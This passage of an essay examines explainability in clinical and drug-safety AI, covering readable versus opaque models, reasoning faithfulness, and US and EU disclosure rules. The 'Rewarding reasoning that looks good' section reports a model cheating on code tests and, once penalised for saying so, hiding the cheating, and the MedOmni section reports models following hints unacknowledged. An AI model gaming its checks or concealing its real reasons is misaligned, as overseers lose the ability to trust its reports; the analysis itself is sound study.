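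The choice of facts affected the scores much more than the choice of model. With two extra facts, whether the person had been diagnosed with heart disease and whether they had had a chest CT scan, all ten models scored about 0.89. But both are often consequences of a heart attack, so they would be of little use for finding people with undiagnosed heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. If one study reported 0.89 for an opaque model with these two facts and another reported 0.84 for a readable model without them, a reader might wrongly attribute the difference to readability.

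The models in this comparison had little room to differ in accuracy, because most inputs were answers to simple survey questions and the outcome was something people already knew about themselves. Patterns are more complicated in intensive care data with hundreds of changing measurements, and an opaque model might be more accurate there.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tried to repair a flaw, as Caruana's team had. At one alert threshold, the readable model found 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Deleting everything in the model that referred to sex left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other inputs partly revealed a person's sex. A further adjustment for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. Simply deleting the asthma term could fall short for the same reason, since wheezing or a particular inhaler could reveal that a patient has asthma. The researchers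 also reduced the gap to about 1 point for an opaque model by setting separate thresholds for men and women, so they did not need a readable model to correct a flaw they already knew about.

Readable models also differ in accuracy and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets from many fields. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, consistently performed best. Methods that try to use as few rules or inputs as possible took much longer to train. So a team that tries one simple decision tree, finds it inaccurate and switches to a black box has not measured how much accuracy it would lose by using the best readable model.

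Doctors also need a tool's stated risks to be right, a property called calibration that AUC does not measure. A tool that reports twice every patient's true risk will still rank patients correctly, but a doctor who uses it to treat anyone above 10% will treat too many. In the 2019 review, 79% of the studies did not address calibration. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) notes that early clinical studies found one such model, TabPFN, at least as good as logistic regression at ranking patients. None of those studies compared its predictions with patients' true risks, which researchers can know only in a simulation.

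### Images and free text

Images are different because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so people could not understand a model from a list of its weights for every pixel in a chest X-ray. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, but she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy.

Free text has a similar problem. A model that counts words in a doctor's notes is easy to understand, but it may treat "no chest pain" and "chest pain" as nearly the same. A language model distinguishes the two easily, but nobody can follow how.

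One compromise is the concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts named findings and then bases its answer only on them. Given a chest X-ray, it might estimate a 90% chance that the heart is enlarged and an 80% chance of fluid in the lungs, and combine the two in a simple sum to predict heart failure. The first step is still opaque, because a doctor can't see how the network decided that the heart is enlarged. But she can check the heart on the X-ray herself, and if she disagrees, she can change that finding and the model will recalculate its answer.

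Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). On knee X-rays, models that first predicted findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joints graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, the ordinary network was somewhat better at identifying the species. Doctors define arthritis grades largely by the same findings the models predicted, which makes the X-ray result less surprising. Predicting named findings first reduces accuracy only slightly when those findings contain nearly all the relevant information.

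Some models are made explainable by basing each diagnosis only on a list of named findings, but for many diagnoses those findings don't capture all the useful information. If a network can detect early cancer from a texture that radiologists have no name for, restricting it to named findings will discard that texture. Developers could let the model use the texture directly, but then the list of findings would no longer fully explain the diagnosis. The probability assigned to a finding can also carry unrelated information. A model might learn to report a 91% probability of an enlarged heart when it detects that the image came from a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for sicker patients, and 90% otherwise. A doctor would see nothing odd about either number. Rounding each finding to yes or no would reduce this leak, but also discard the model's uncertainty about the finding.

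The same approach could work for notes. A language model could extract each named finding along with its source sentence, and a readable score could combine the findings. The clinician could then check each finding against the note. The accuracy lost would again depend on what the list of findings leaves out.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model usually explains itself in the text it generates, so asking for an explanation may also change its answer. Xu and colleagues tested nine small open models in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* and found that step-by-step reasoning did not usually improve accuracy. The median change was a loss of 0.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between models. Three of the most accurate models changed by no more than 1 point, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 and Meditron-7B lost 15.4.

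The researchers attribute Meditron's loss of accuracy to the format, which disrupted the model's writing. Some of the loss may therefore come from small models that follow instructions badly, and it may disappear in larger ones. The test also left out long calculations, where writing down intermediate results should help most, and models trained specifically to reason.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a more general conflict between performance and safety. They gave seven models 1,804 medical questions, first without a hint and then with 14 different hints toward particular answers, such as a suggestion from the user or a highlighted option. They measured performance as accuracy without hints, and safety as a combination of how often a model resisted the hints and how often, when it gave in, its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across the seven models, the correlation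 between performance and safety was −0.53, so the more accurate models tended to score lower on safety.

Seven models are too few to establish this, because a correlation of −0.53 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.4. The models' average accuracy also ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%.

The combined safety score also makes the result hard to interpret. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, and both it and o4-mini-high resisted misleading hints about 10 points better than the open models did. GPT-4o's weakness was transparency, as its reasoning acknowledged the hints it followed only 20% to 30% of the time. The open model QwQ-32B acknowledged such hints up to 84% of the time but had the lowest accuracy. Ji and colleagues excluded o4-mini-high, which often did not print its reasoning, from the test of acknowledgement, but still describe its overall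 safety as low.

QwQ's low accuracy doesn't show that transparent reasoning makes a model less accurate, either. It did better than GPT-4o on questions that described a patient (87.1% against 83.3%) and worse on calculations (73.6% against 84.1%). The researchers limited every answer to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have cut off QwQ's long calculations before it reached an answer. The study also compares seven different models, so it can't separate the effect of explaining from their other differences. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without pressure to explain itself.

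### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Training a model to give better explanations carries a different risk, which is that the model may learn to leave out information it still relies on. A developer might use a second model to grade the first one's diagnostic reasoning, giving higher grades for citing examination findings and lower grades for relying on an earlier doctor's label. For the patient with shortness of breath whose record wrongly says "known heart failure", the model can raise its grade by giving less weight to the label and more to the swollen ankles. It can also raise its grade by continuing to rely on the label without mentioning it. The grader receives the same text in both cases, so it rewards both equally.

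If the second change is easier to learn, training will produce reasoning that looks better but reveals less. Before training, a doctor might have read "the record says known heart failure" and checked the label, but afterward she would have no reason to check it.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that sometimes cheated on the tests that scored its code, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When the researchers penalised the model for such statements, it eventually stopped making many of them but kept cheating. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a medical model, but the mechanism isn't specific to programming.

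In September 2026, OpenAI said it hides the chain of thought from automated graders, which prevents them from rewarding reasoning for looking good. This precaution is sensible but may not fully protect the reasoning. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so if training teaches it to omit something from its answers, the network may start omitting it from its reasoning too.

The precaution also has a drawback for clinicians, because reasoning that hasn't been trained to be readable can be long, repetitive and hard to follow. If a developer makes it more readable for doctors, it becomes less useful for finding out what went wrong. A developer could keep the raw reasoning for investigators and train the model to write a separate explanation for doctors, who would still need to check it against the patient's record.

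### What explanations cost the reader

Explanations take time to read, even when they don't make the software less accurate. If a pharmacist checks 200 orders in a shift and each explanation takes 40 seconds to read, she would spend more than two hours reading explanations. Reading them only for the 20 orders that surprised her would take about 13 minutes, but she would miss any mistake that looked ordinary.

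A readable model that is less accurate on its own can still lead to fewer mistakes if its users catch a larger share of its errors. In an invented example, an opaque model is wrong in 80 of every 1,000 cases. Its users catch 20% of those errors, or 16, so 64 reach patients. A readable model is wrong in 110 of every 1,000 cases, so its users would have to catch 46 errors, or 42%, to bring the number reaching patients down to 64.

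Explanations can also lead reviewers to reject good advice. If they cause reviewers to override 1% of the readable model's 890 correct recommendations, that adds about 9 mistakes. The reviewers then have to catch 55 of the model's 110 errors, or 50%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Opaque model | Readable model | Readable model, some good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 80 | 110 | 110 |
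| Errors caught | 16 (20%) | 46 (42%) | 55 (50%) |
| Good advice overridden | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mistakes that remain | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In general, if a model is wrong in a fraction e of cases, reviewers catch a fraction c of its errors, and they override a fraction w of its correct advice, the fraction of final mistakes is:

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

The 50% figure assumes that reviewers of the opaque model never override good advice. If they also overrode good advice 1% of the time, the two groups would lose about the same number of correct recommendations, and the readable model would again need a catch rate of about 42%. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a case of sepsis is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

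Reviewers would have to catch more than double the share of errors they caught before, and the experiments on clinicians found no improvement close to that. Most of those experiments, though, tested heat maps or written explanations of opaque models rather than readable models. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a readable model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asking people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Doctors might notice more mistakes because they know more about their patients than most people know about apartments, but they also have less time.

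Which model is better depends partly on how much time reviewers have. Suppose they catch 60% of the readable model's errors when they read its explanation and 20% when they don't. If they have time to read the explanations for half the cases, chosen at random, they will catch 40% of the errors overall. This is just short of the 42% they need, so the hospital would be slightly better off with the opaque model. If they had time for 60% of cases, they would catch 44%, and the readable model would be the better choice.

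Reviewers can catch a much smaller share of errors when the readable model is nearly as accurate, as it was in the heart attack survey. If it were wrong in 81 cases instead of 80, they would need to catch only 21% of its errors. A hospital would then risk little by choosing it, even if the explanations helped only slightly. If the accuracy gap were large, as it may be for some images, the explanations would have to help reviewers catch many more errors.

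### What the public prefers

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each made up of 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors considered three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

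The jurors generally favoured accuracy in the kidney case, whereas Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model to decide who gets scarce dialysis, even if it were somewhat less accurate. The jurors' reasons for favouring accuracy included the effect of the decisions on individuals and on society. Those who emphasised explanations thought these would help people learn from decisions and find biases.

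A Danish survey gave a different impression. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug and other colleagues asked adults to choose between hypothetical hospital systems that varied in several ways at once. Respondents cared most that a physician kept final responsibility for treatment, and explainability came next. Such results depend on the options offered, because people will care less about accuracy if all the systems in the survey are fairly accurate, and more if one of them is much worse.

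The jurors also had to assume that a better explanation meant a less accurate system. That trade-off may not exist when a risk score is calculated from a table of test results, because a readable model may be just as accurate. It may be real for image classifiers that analyze scans, and judging by the juries, many patients would then choose the more accurate system.

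## What must a clinical tool disclose by law?

Neither US nor EU law requires every clinical AI tool to explain its recommendations. In the US, a developer can keep some software outside medical device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for its advice. A separate US rule requires developers of certified record systems to supply facts about predictive tools, but the government is ending it in December 2026. The EU's AI Act has rules on both kinds of information, but most of the relevant ones do not apply yet.

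### The US test

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
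2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

An image classifier fails the first criterion, so it is a device whether or not it comes with a heat map. Software that gives advice directly to patients fails the third criterion.

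The fourth criterion is a condition for exemption from device regulation. A developer who can't or won't meet it may still market the software as a device, so US law permits tools that don't let clinicians review the basis for their advice. The FDA has authority over these tools, though it does not usually require a clinical trial.

### What the FDA recommends showing

The FDA recommends disclosing four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. The table shows an example of each for a tool that advises on apixaban doses, based on the case of the patient with the outdated creatinine result.

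| Recommended information | For the apixaban tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Routine dosing advice for doctors and pharmacists treating adults with atrial fibrillation |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | Age, a recent weight and the latest creatinine |
| How the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on which patients | Rules from the drug's label, with test results from named hospitals |
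| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | 82 years, 64 kg, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL from five months ago |

A developer can write the first three entries once, for all patients. Only the last entry would help the doctor find the mistake, and only if the tool displayed the date. The FDA mentions missing, corrupted and unexpected values but not old ones, so a developer might not think to include the date.

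Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One tool ranks treatments for cancer and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool meets the fourth criterion because it provides the full study reports, explains its ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool fails the criterion because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

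In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and reports a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because clinicians can't tell what information it considered, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. London might think a good enough track record justifies relying on this tool, but that record would not satisfy the fourth criterion.

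The guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach if it still lets clinicians review the basis for the advice.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, stresses that the four statutory criteria have not changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise finds no fundamental deregulatory shift.

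The most important change in the 2026 guidance concerns software that gives a single answer. An earlier FDA graphic listed risk scores and probabilities among the outputs that made software a device. A single specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a score that predicts the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. For such scores, whether the FDA enforces the rules will now often depend on the fourth criterion.

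The FDA also loosened its wording about algorithms. In 2022, it called for plain-language information on the inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the datasets and the validation, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*. In its 2026 guidance, it recommends a summary of the "general approach", which "could include" the logic or methods. A developer would have only a weak argument that naming the technique is enough. The FDA does list "AI/ML techniques" among its examples of a general approach, but it also says that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient helps clinicians understand the basis for a recommendation.

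The additions also include advice to show the most decision-relevant information first, to avoid information overload. This is sensible because clinicians can't read a long log at the bedside, but it leaves the developer to decide what is relevant, and the apixaban agent's summary left out the only date that mattered.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because, in the FDA's view, the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency used to consider urgency under the third criterion as well, but removed the last references to urgency from that criterion when it reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026.

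The FDA regulates software that supports urgent decisions as a device because of automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. Its definition of automation bias also covers failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, however good its explanations are.

This probably applies even to a program that calculates NEWS2 and raises a sepsis alarm. A nurse can redo that sum in under a minute, so the FDA's reason is much less convincing in this case. At the FDA town hall, an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that software making some predictions about the next 24 hours may not be one either. It depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

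The FDA also considers how automated the software is, but its guidance does not set a limit. An agent that drafts an order for a doctor to sign invites less scrutiny from the doctor than one that lists three options, but the FDA does not say whether this difference would change its decision.

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice showed that a clinician who has time to review a recommendation can still review it poorly. The FDA does not generally require evidence that clinicians catch errors. It says some developers may need usability testing, but at the town hall it did not recommend specific tests to show that a tool meets the criterion.

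### Could a language model pass?

The FDA has said that a tool built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. This only restates the criterion, so the rest of this subsection and the next are an interpretation of the guidance, not the FDA's position.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a treatment for a patient with chronic kidney disease, links to a guideline and offers a page describing the underlying model. The link and the page probably wouldn't be enough to meet the disclosure requirements. The mammogram software failed partly because it did not disclose what it took from the patient's record, and a chatbot would have the same problem if it disclosed only that it had read the record. The developer would also have to state the intended use, report test results on similar patients and show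 how this patient meets the guideline's criteria.

Describing the data would be harder. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may not know what data the model was trained on. The company could describe the patients it tested the finished product on, but the guidance doesn't specify whether the FDA would accept that instead.

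The citations would also have to support the advice, and many guideline citations in the audit test by Chatrath and colleagues did not. A doctor who follows a link and finds nothing relevant cannot review the basis for the advice. A link to an abstract might also be inadequate, since the depression tool failed for not providing full study reports.

An answer that a model recalls from training could also fail the second criterion, because the model can't reliably show where the information came from. The FDA treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that cannot be verified as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources".

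A narrow tool that answers non-urgent questions from a fixed set of guidelines therefore has a reasonable chance of passing, but a general-purpose chatbot that diagnoses patients from its training data has very little chance.

### Reviewable grounds or faithful reasons

The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or whatever caused the software to produce it. These are the same for a simple program that compares the patient's creatinine with the limit on a drug's label, but a language model may cite the label without having used it to produce the recommendation.

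The fourth criterion is meant to ensure that clinicians rely on their own judgement. This favours the first meaning, because they can check the evidence without knowing how the model arrived at its answer.

However, some of the FDA's wording supports the second reading. It refers to the inputs "used to generate" recommendations, the studies "being relied upon", and the variables that "influenced" the mammogram advice. A tool would misstate all of these if it displayed a breathing rate when an order for blood cultures had determined its output.

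The FDA probably expects the displayed basis for a recommendation to be the real one, but the criterion seems to cover only whether clinicians can review it. The guidance contains no instruction to remove a cited fact and see whether the recommendation changes. A developer could use SHAP to list "key variables", although SHAP can credit an input that the model never used.

### Facts about predictive tools in US health records

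Another US rule, HTI-1, concerned the tool in general. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

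ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified systems to supply "source attributes", or facts about decision-support tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to make these facts available in plain language, on the screen or through a link. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to ask for them.

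Source attributes can prevent some serious mistakes. For instance, the developer of a pneumonia model could state that deciding whether to send asthmatic patients home is outside the model's scope. But source attributes don't show why a patient received a particular score.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

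ONC published the final rule in October 2026, dropping many of its other proposed cuts but going ahead with this one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that, from 28 December 2026, the rule removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users engaged little with the information, according to National Law Review. This is weak evidence that the information was useless, because developers bear the cost of supplying it and busy doctors were never its most likely readers. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis model has far more use for a description of the patients the model was tested on.

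Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. But hospital and clinician groups objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools without standardised disclosures (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. This category covers most diagnostic and treatment software. Software can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

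Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its training data and its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output.

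To "interpret" a score could mean knowing what it predicts or knowing why the patient received it. Knowing that most of a sepsis model's alerts are false, for example, tells a doctor how seriously to take an alert but not what caused it. Article 13 clearly requires the first kind of knowledge, but the words "where applicable" suggest that it does not always require the second.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to regulate tools for urgent decisions as devices, while the EU requires developers to design against it. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that staff must catch, so a developer might claim to comply by displaying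 a warning, even if everyone ignored it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for medical devices. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), another National Law Review article.

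### Which patients can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

In health care, Annex III covers these uses:

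- sorting emergency patients by urgency
- classifying emergency calls and dispatching ambulances
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for health care services
- assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover ordinary diagnosis or treatment. Suppose triage software in an emergency department gives a woman with chest pain a low priority, a nurse accepts the rating, and the woman has a heart attack in the waiting room. She could ask the hospital what part the software played and why she had to wait. If an image classifier misses a man's lung cancer and his doctor sends him home, he has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the classifier is high-risk only as a medical device.

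A sepsis score might count as emergency triage if the hospital used it to decide whom to see first, but it probably wouldn't on an ordinary ward. A triage tool that is also a medical device should still fall under Article 86, since the article depends on the listed use. Patients probably can't rely on their Article 86 right before December 2027, because it depends on the same high-risk classification as the postponed duties.

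Even the woman in the emergency department might not learn why the software gave her a low priority. The hospital could explain that the nurse followed the software's suggestion and that the patient's pulse and blood pressure were normal. That explanation would describe the software's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, although her age might have determined the output. The hospital can pass on only what it knows, so the value of the right depends on what the developer has disclosed under Article 13.

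### Whether any rule tests faithfulness

The rules differ in what they cover and who receives the information:

| Rule | Recipient | About the tool | About one recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Clinician | Purpose, inputs, development and testing | The basis, with facts about the patient |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Users of certified records | Source attributes | Nothing |
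| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital | Accuracy, limits and risks | Enough to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | Capacities and limits | Help with interpreting the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected patient | Its role in the decision | The main elements of the decision |

None of these rules sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Article 13 comes closest, because it requires the instructions to be correct. If a developer wrote that a heat map shows what its classifier relied on, but the map would look the same even if the classifier's weights were random, the instructions would be wrong. The developer could avoid this by claiming only, for example, that the map "highlights regions that may be of interest".

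## What must AI tools for drug safety and manufacturing explain?

People who monitor drug safety or make medicines usually have more time to check a recommendation than a clinician does, but someone may have to check it again years later. The first person to check it might be a safety assessor, who judges whether a drug could have harmed a patient, or a member of a factory's quality unit, which approves or rejects each batch. By the time a government inspector asks why the factory released a batch, the person who approved it may have left and the company may have replaced the software.

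These readers need a record as well as an explanation. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes a proposed revision of the EU's manufacturing rules that would require all documentation to stay complete and readable throughout its lifecycle. An inspector can make little use of a persuasive explanation unless she can trace it to the documents behind it and to the version of the software that generated it.

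### How a tool assesses a side-effect report

Drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, relies heavily on reports of suspected reactions in individual patients. The World Health Organization set up a programme to share these reports between countries in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes this history and gives language models that extract data from reports as one example of AI in current drug-safety work.

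A tool built on a language model might handle a report like this:

1. It extracts the patient's details, the drugs, the dates and the suspected reaction from forms, letters and emails.
2. It matches the reaction to a term in a standard medical dictionary and looks for other reports of the same case.
3. It answers a set of questions about whether the drug caused the reaction.
4. It proposes a category, such as "probable", which an assessor accepts or changes.

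A mistake in the first step affects all the others. Joe Hakim and colleagues (2025) built safeguards against some of these mistakes for a language model that translated safety reports and turned them into readable text. The safeguards screened out unsuitable documents, checked for incorrect drug names and reaction terms, and marked passages where the model was uncertain. None of them required explaining how the model produced its text. But a program that checks drug names will not detect that the model left out another possible cause of the reaction.

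Jihye Choi and colleagues (2024) built MALADE, a system of several agents that reads drug labels, decides whether a type of drug causes a particular harm, and gives its reasons. Its answers had an AUC of about 0.90 when compared with a reference list of known effects, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of its reasons.

### An overlooked cause

Assessors often use the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. It has ten questions, and each answer adds or subtracts points. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

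Suppose a woman starts taking lisinopril for high blood pressure on 3 March and develops a dry cough on 17 March. She stops the drug on 2 April, and by 20 April the cough has gone. The tool scores the report as follows:

| Question | Evidence the tool gives | Tool's score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | The label lists cough | +1 | +1 |
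| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | Drug 3 March, cough 17 March | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped? | Stopped 2 April, recovered by 20 April | +1 | +1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | No other cause reported | +2 | −1 |
| Six other questions | No information | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6, probable** | **3, possible** |

The fourth score is wrong because the tool did not read a scanned letter attached to the report. The letter says that the woman had flu in mid-March, and flu can leave a cough that lasts for weeks.

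The tool should not have given 2 points even if there had been no letter. The scale gives those points when the assessor has found no other cause that could explain the reaction, and gives none when the answer is unknown. A report that doesn't mention other illnesses leaves the answer unknown, so the question should get 0 points. The total would then be 4, which is still only "possible". The tool reached "probable" by treating missing information as evidence that there was no other cause, much as the agents in the audit test gave definite answers that the patient's record could not support.

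Suppose the tool had instead written a paragraph saying that cough is a recognised effect of lisinopril, that this patient's cough began two weeks after she started the drug and cleared up after she stopped, and that the drug is therefore the probable cause. Every fact in it would be true. An experienced assessor might notice that it doesn't discuss other causes, but nothing in the paragraph would draw her attention to the omission. The table does, because it has to include an answer about other causes, which she can check by opening the attachments.

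She still has to open them. The tool could make this easier by listing the documents it read, so she could see that it had skipped one. It could also quote the passage that supports each answer and write "unknown" where it found none.

An itemised answer may also be unfaithful, because a language model could select "probable" first and then choose item scores that add up to at least 5. A developer can prevent this by having the model answer only the ten questions and using ordinary software to add the points, as in the models that first predict named findings and then combine them. The total then depends only on the answers in the table, although how the model arrived at each answer remains opaque.

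The table also lets the assessor object to individual points the scale awards, which she couldn't do if she saw only the total. The patient still gets a point because her cough improved after she stopped the drug. An assessor who knows about the flu can see that this is weak evidence that the drug caused the cough, because a cough from flu would probably have improved by then anyway.

### What drug-safety guidance asks for

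CIOMS published its report on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working groups*. Experts from regulators, companies and research organisations wrote the report, which offers non-binding good practice. Its abstract compares AI tools to medicines, which need approved uses, doses, known side effects and warnings.

The CIOMS report on AI in pharmacovigilance covers explainability in a section of its transparency chapter. Durand (2025), in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, summarised the draft a month before publication. Under the draft, developers should describe the general logic by which a model reaches its results, when they know it. If they can't explain the model, they should acknowledge and discuss this. So a company may use a tool it can't explain, as long as it is open about this.

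The demand for testing is firmer. Durand says an evaluation should show acceptable results under realistic conditions, and developers should pay special attention to rare events. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports point to an unknown danger. A tool that flags no reports is right about 99.9% of them but useless for finding the danger, and explaining its 9,990 correct results would not reveal that failure. Its developer therefore has to report how many of the 10 it found.

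The appendix on explainability includes a screen from the FDA's Information Visualization Platform that focuses on features supporting a classification. Those would have been the wrong features to look at in the lisinopril case, because the evidence that mattered counted against the drug. An assessor needs to see the features for and against a classification.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines for the EU, is planning its own guidance. According to notes of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026), the agency and its committee on drug-safety risks will write it as a set of questions and answers. The notes describe the CIOMS report as an important foundation. European regulators are also considering AI for screening the medical literature, sorting serious reports and helping experts judge cases.

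Companies at the meeting wanted templates, checklists and clear limits on generative AI. The regulators warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because much depends on context. But some details would apply to almost any tool that assesses causes, such as whether it must distinguish "no other cause" from "no information".

### Explanations as part of factory testing

The EU's most specific proposal on explanation in the drug industry concerns manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, worked on the draft with the EMA's inspectors. The draft covers "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be one.

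Two short clauses deal with explainability. While a company tests a model, its system should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Before the company approves the test results, someone should review those features to ensure that the model bases its decisions on relevant ones.

Like a developer, the reviewer can look for shortcuts across many heat maps, while a doctor sees only one. If the company photographed most of its cracked test vials on a tray with a scratch in one corner, the maps may keep marking that corner. An engineer can then photograph the same vials on another tray and see whether the model still rejects them. The Danish Medicines Agency similarly asks, in its list of questions about algorithms, which features affect the output most and whether the test data include hard cases, such as a husky that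 looks like a wolf.

However, the draft does not tell companies to check the explanation method itself, which might mark the crack even if the model relied on something else. The review would be much more useful if the engineer were required to change the marked feature and rerun the model, at least for a sample of vials.

The draft covers testing in far more detail than explanation. Four of its ten sections cover setting pass marks, choosing test data, keeping those data separate from development, and running the test. An expert in the process must approve the pass marks before the test begins, and the model should do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92 of every 100 cracked vials, the model should catch at least 92. The draft sets no pass mark for the review of features, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same heat maps.

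It may be hard to decide how accurate an AI tool must be because, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate.

### When the model should decline to decide

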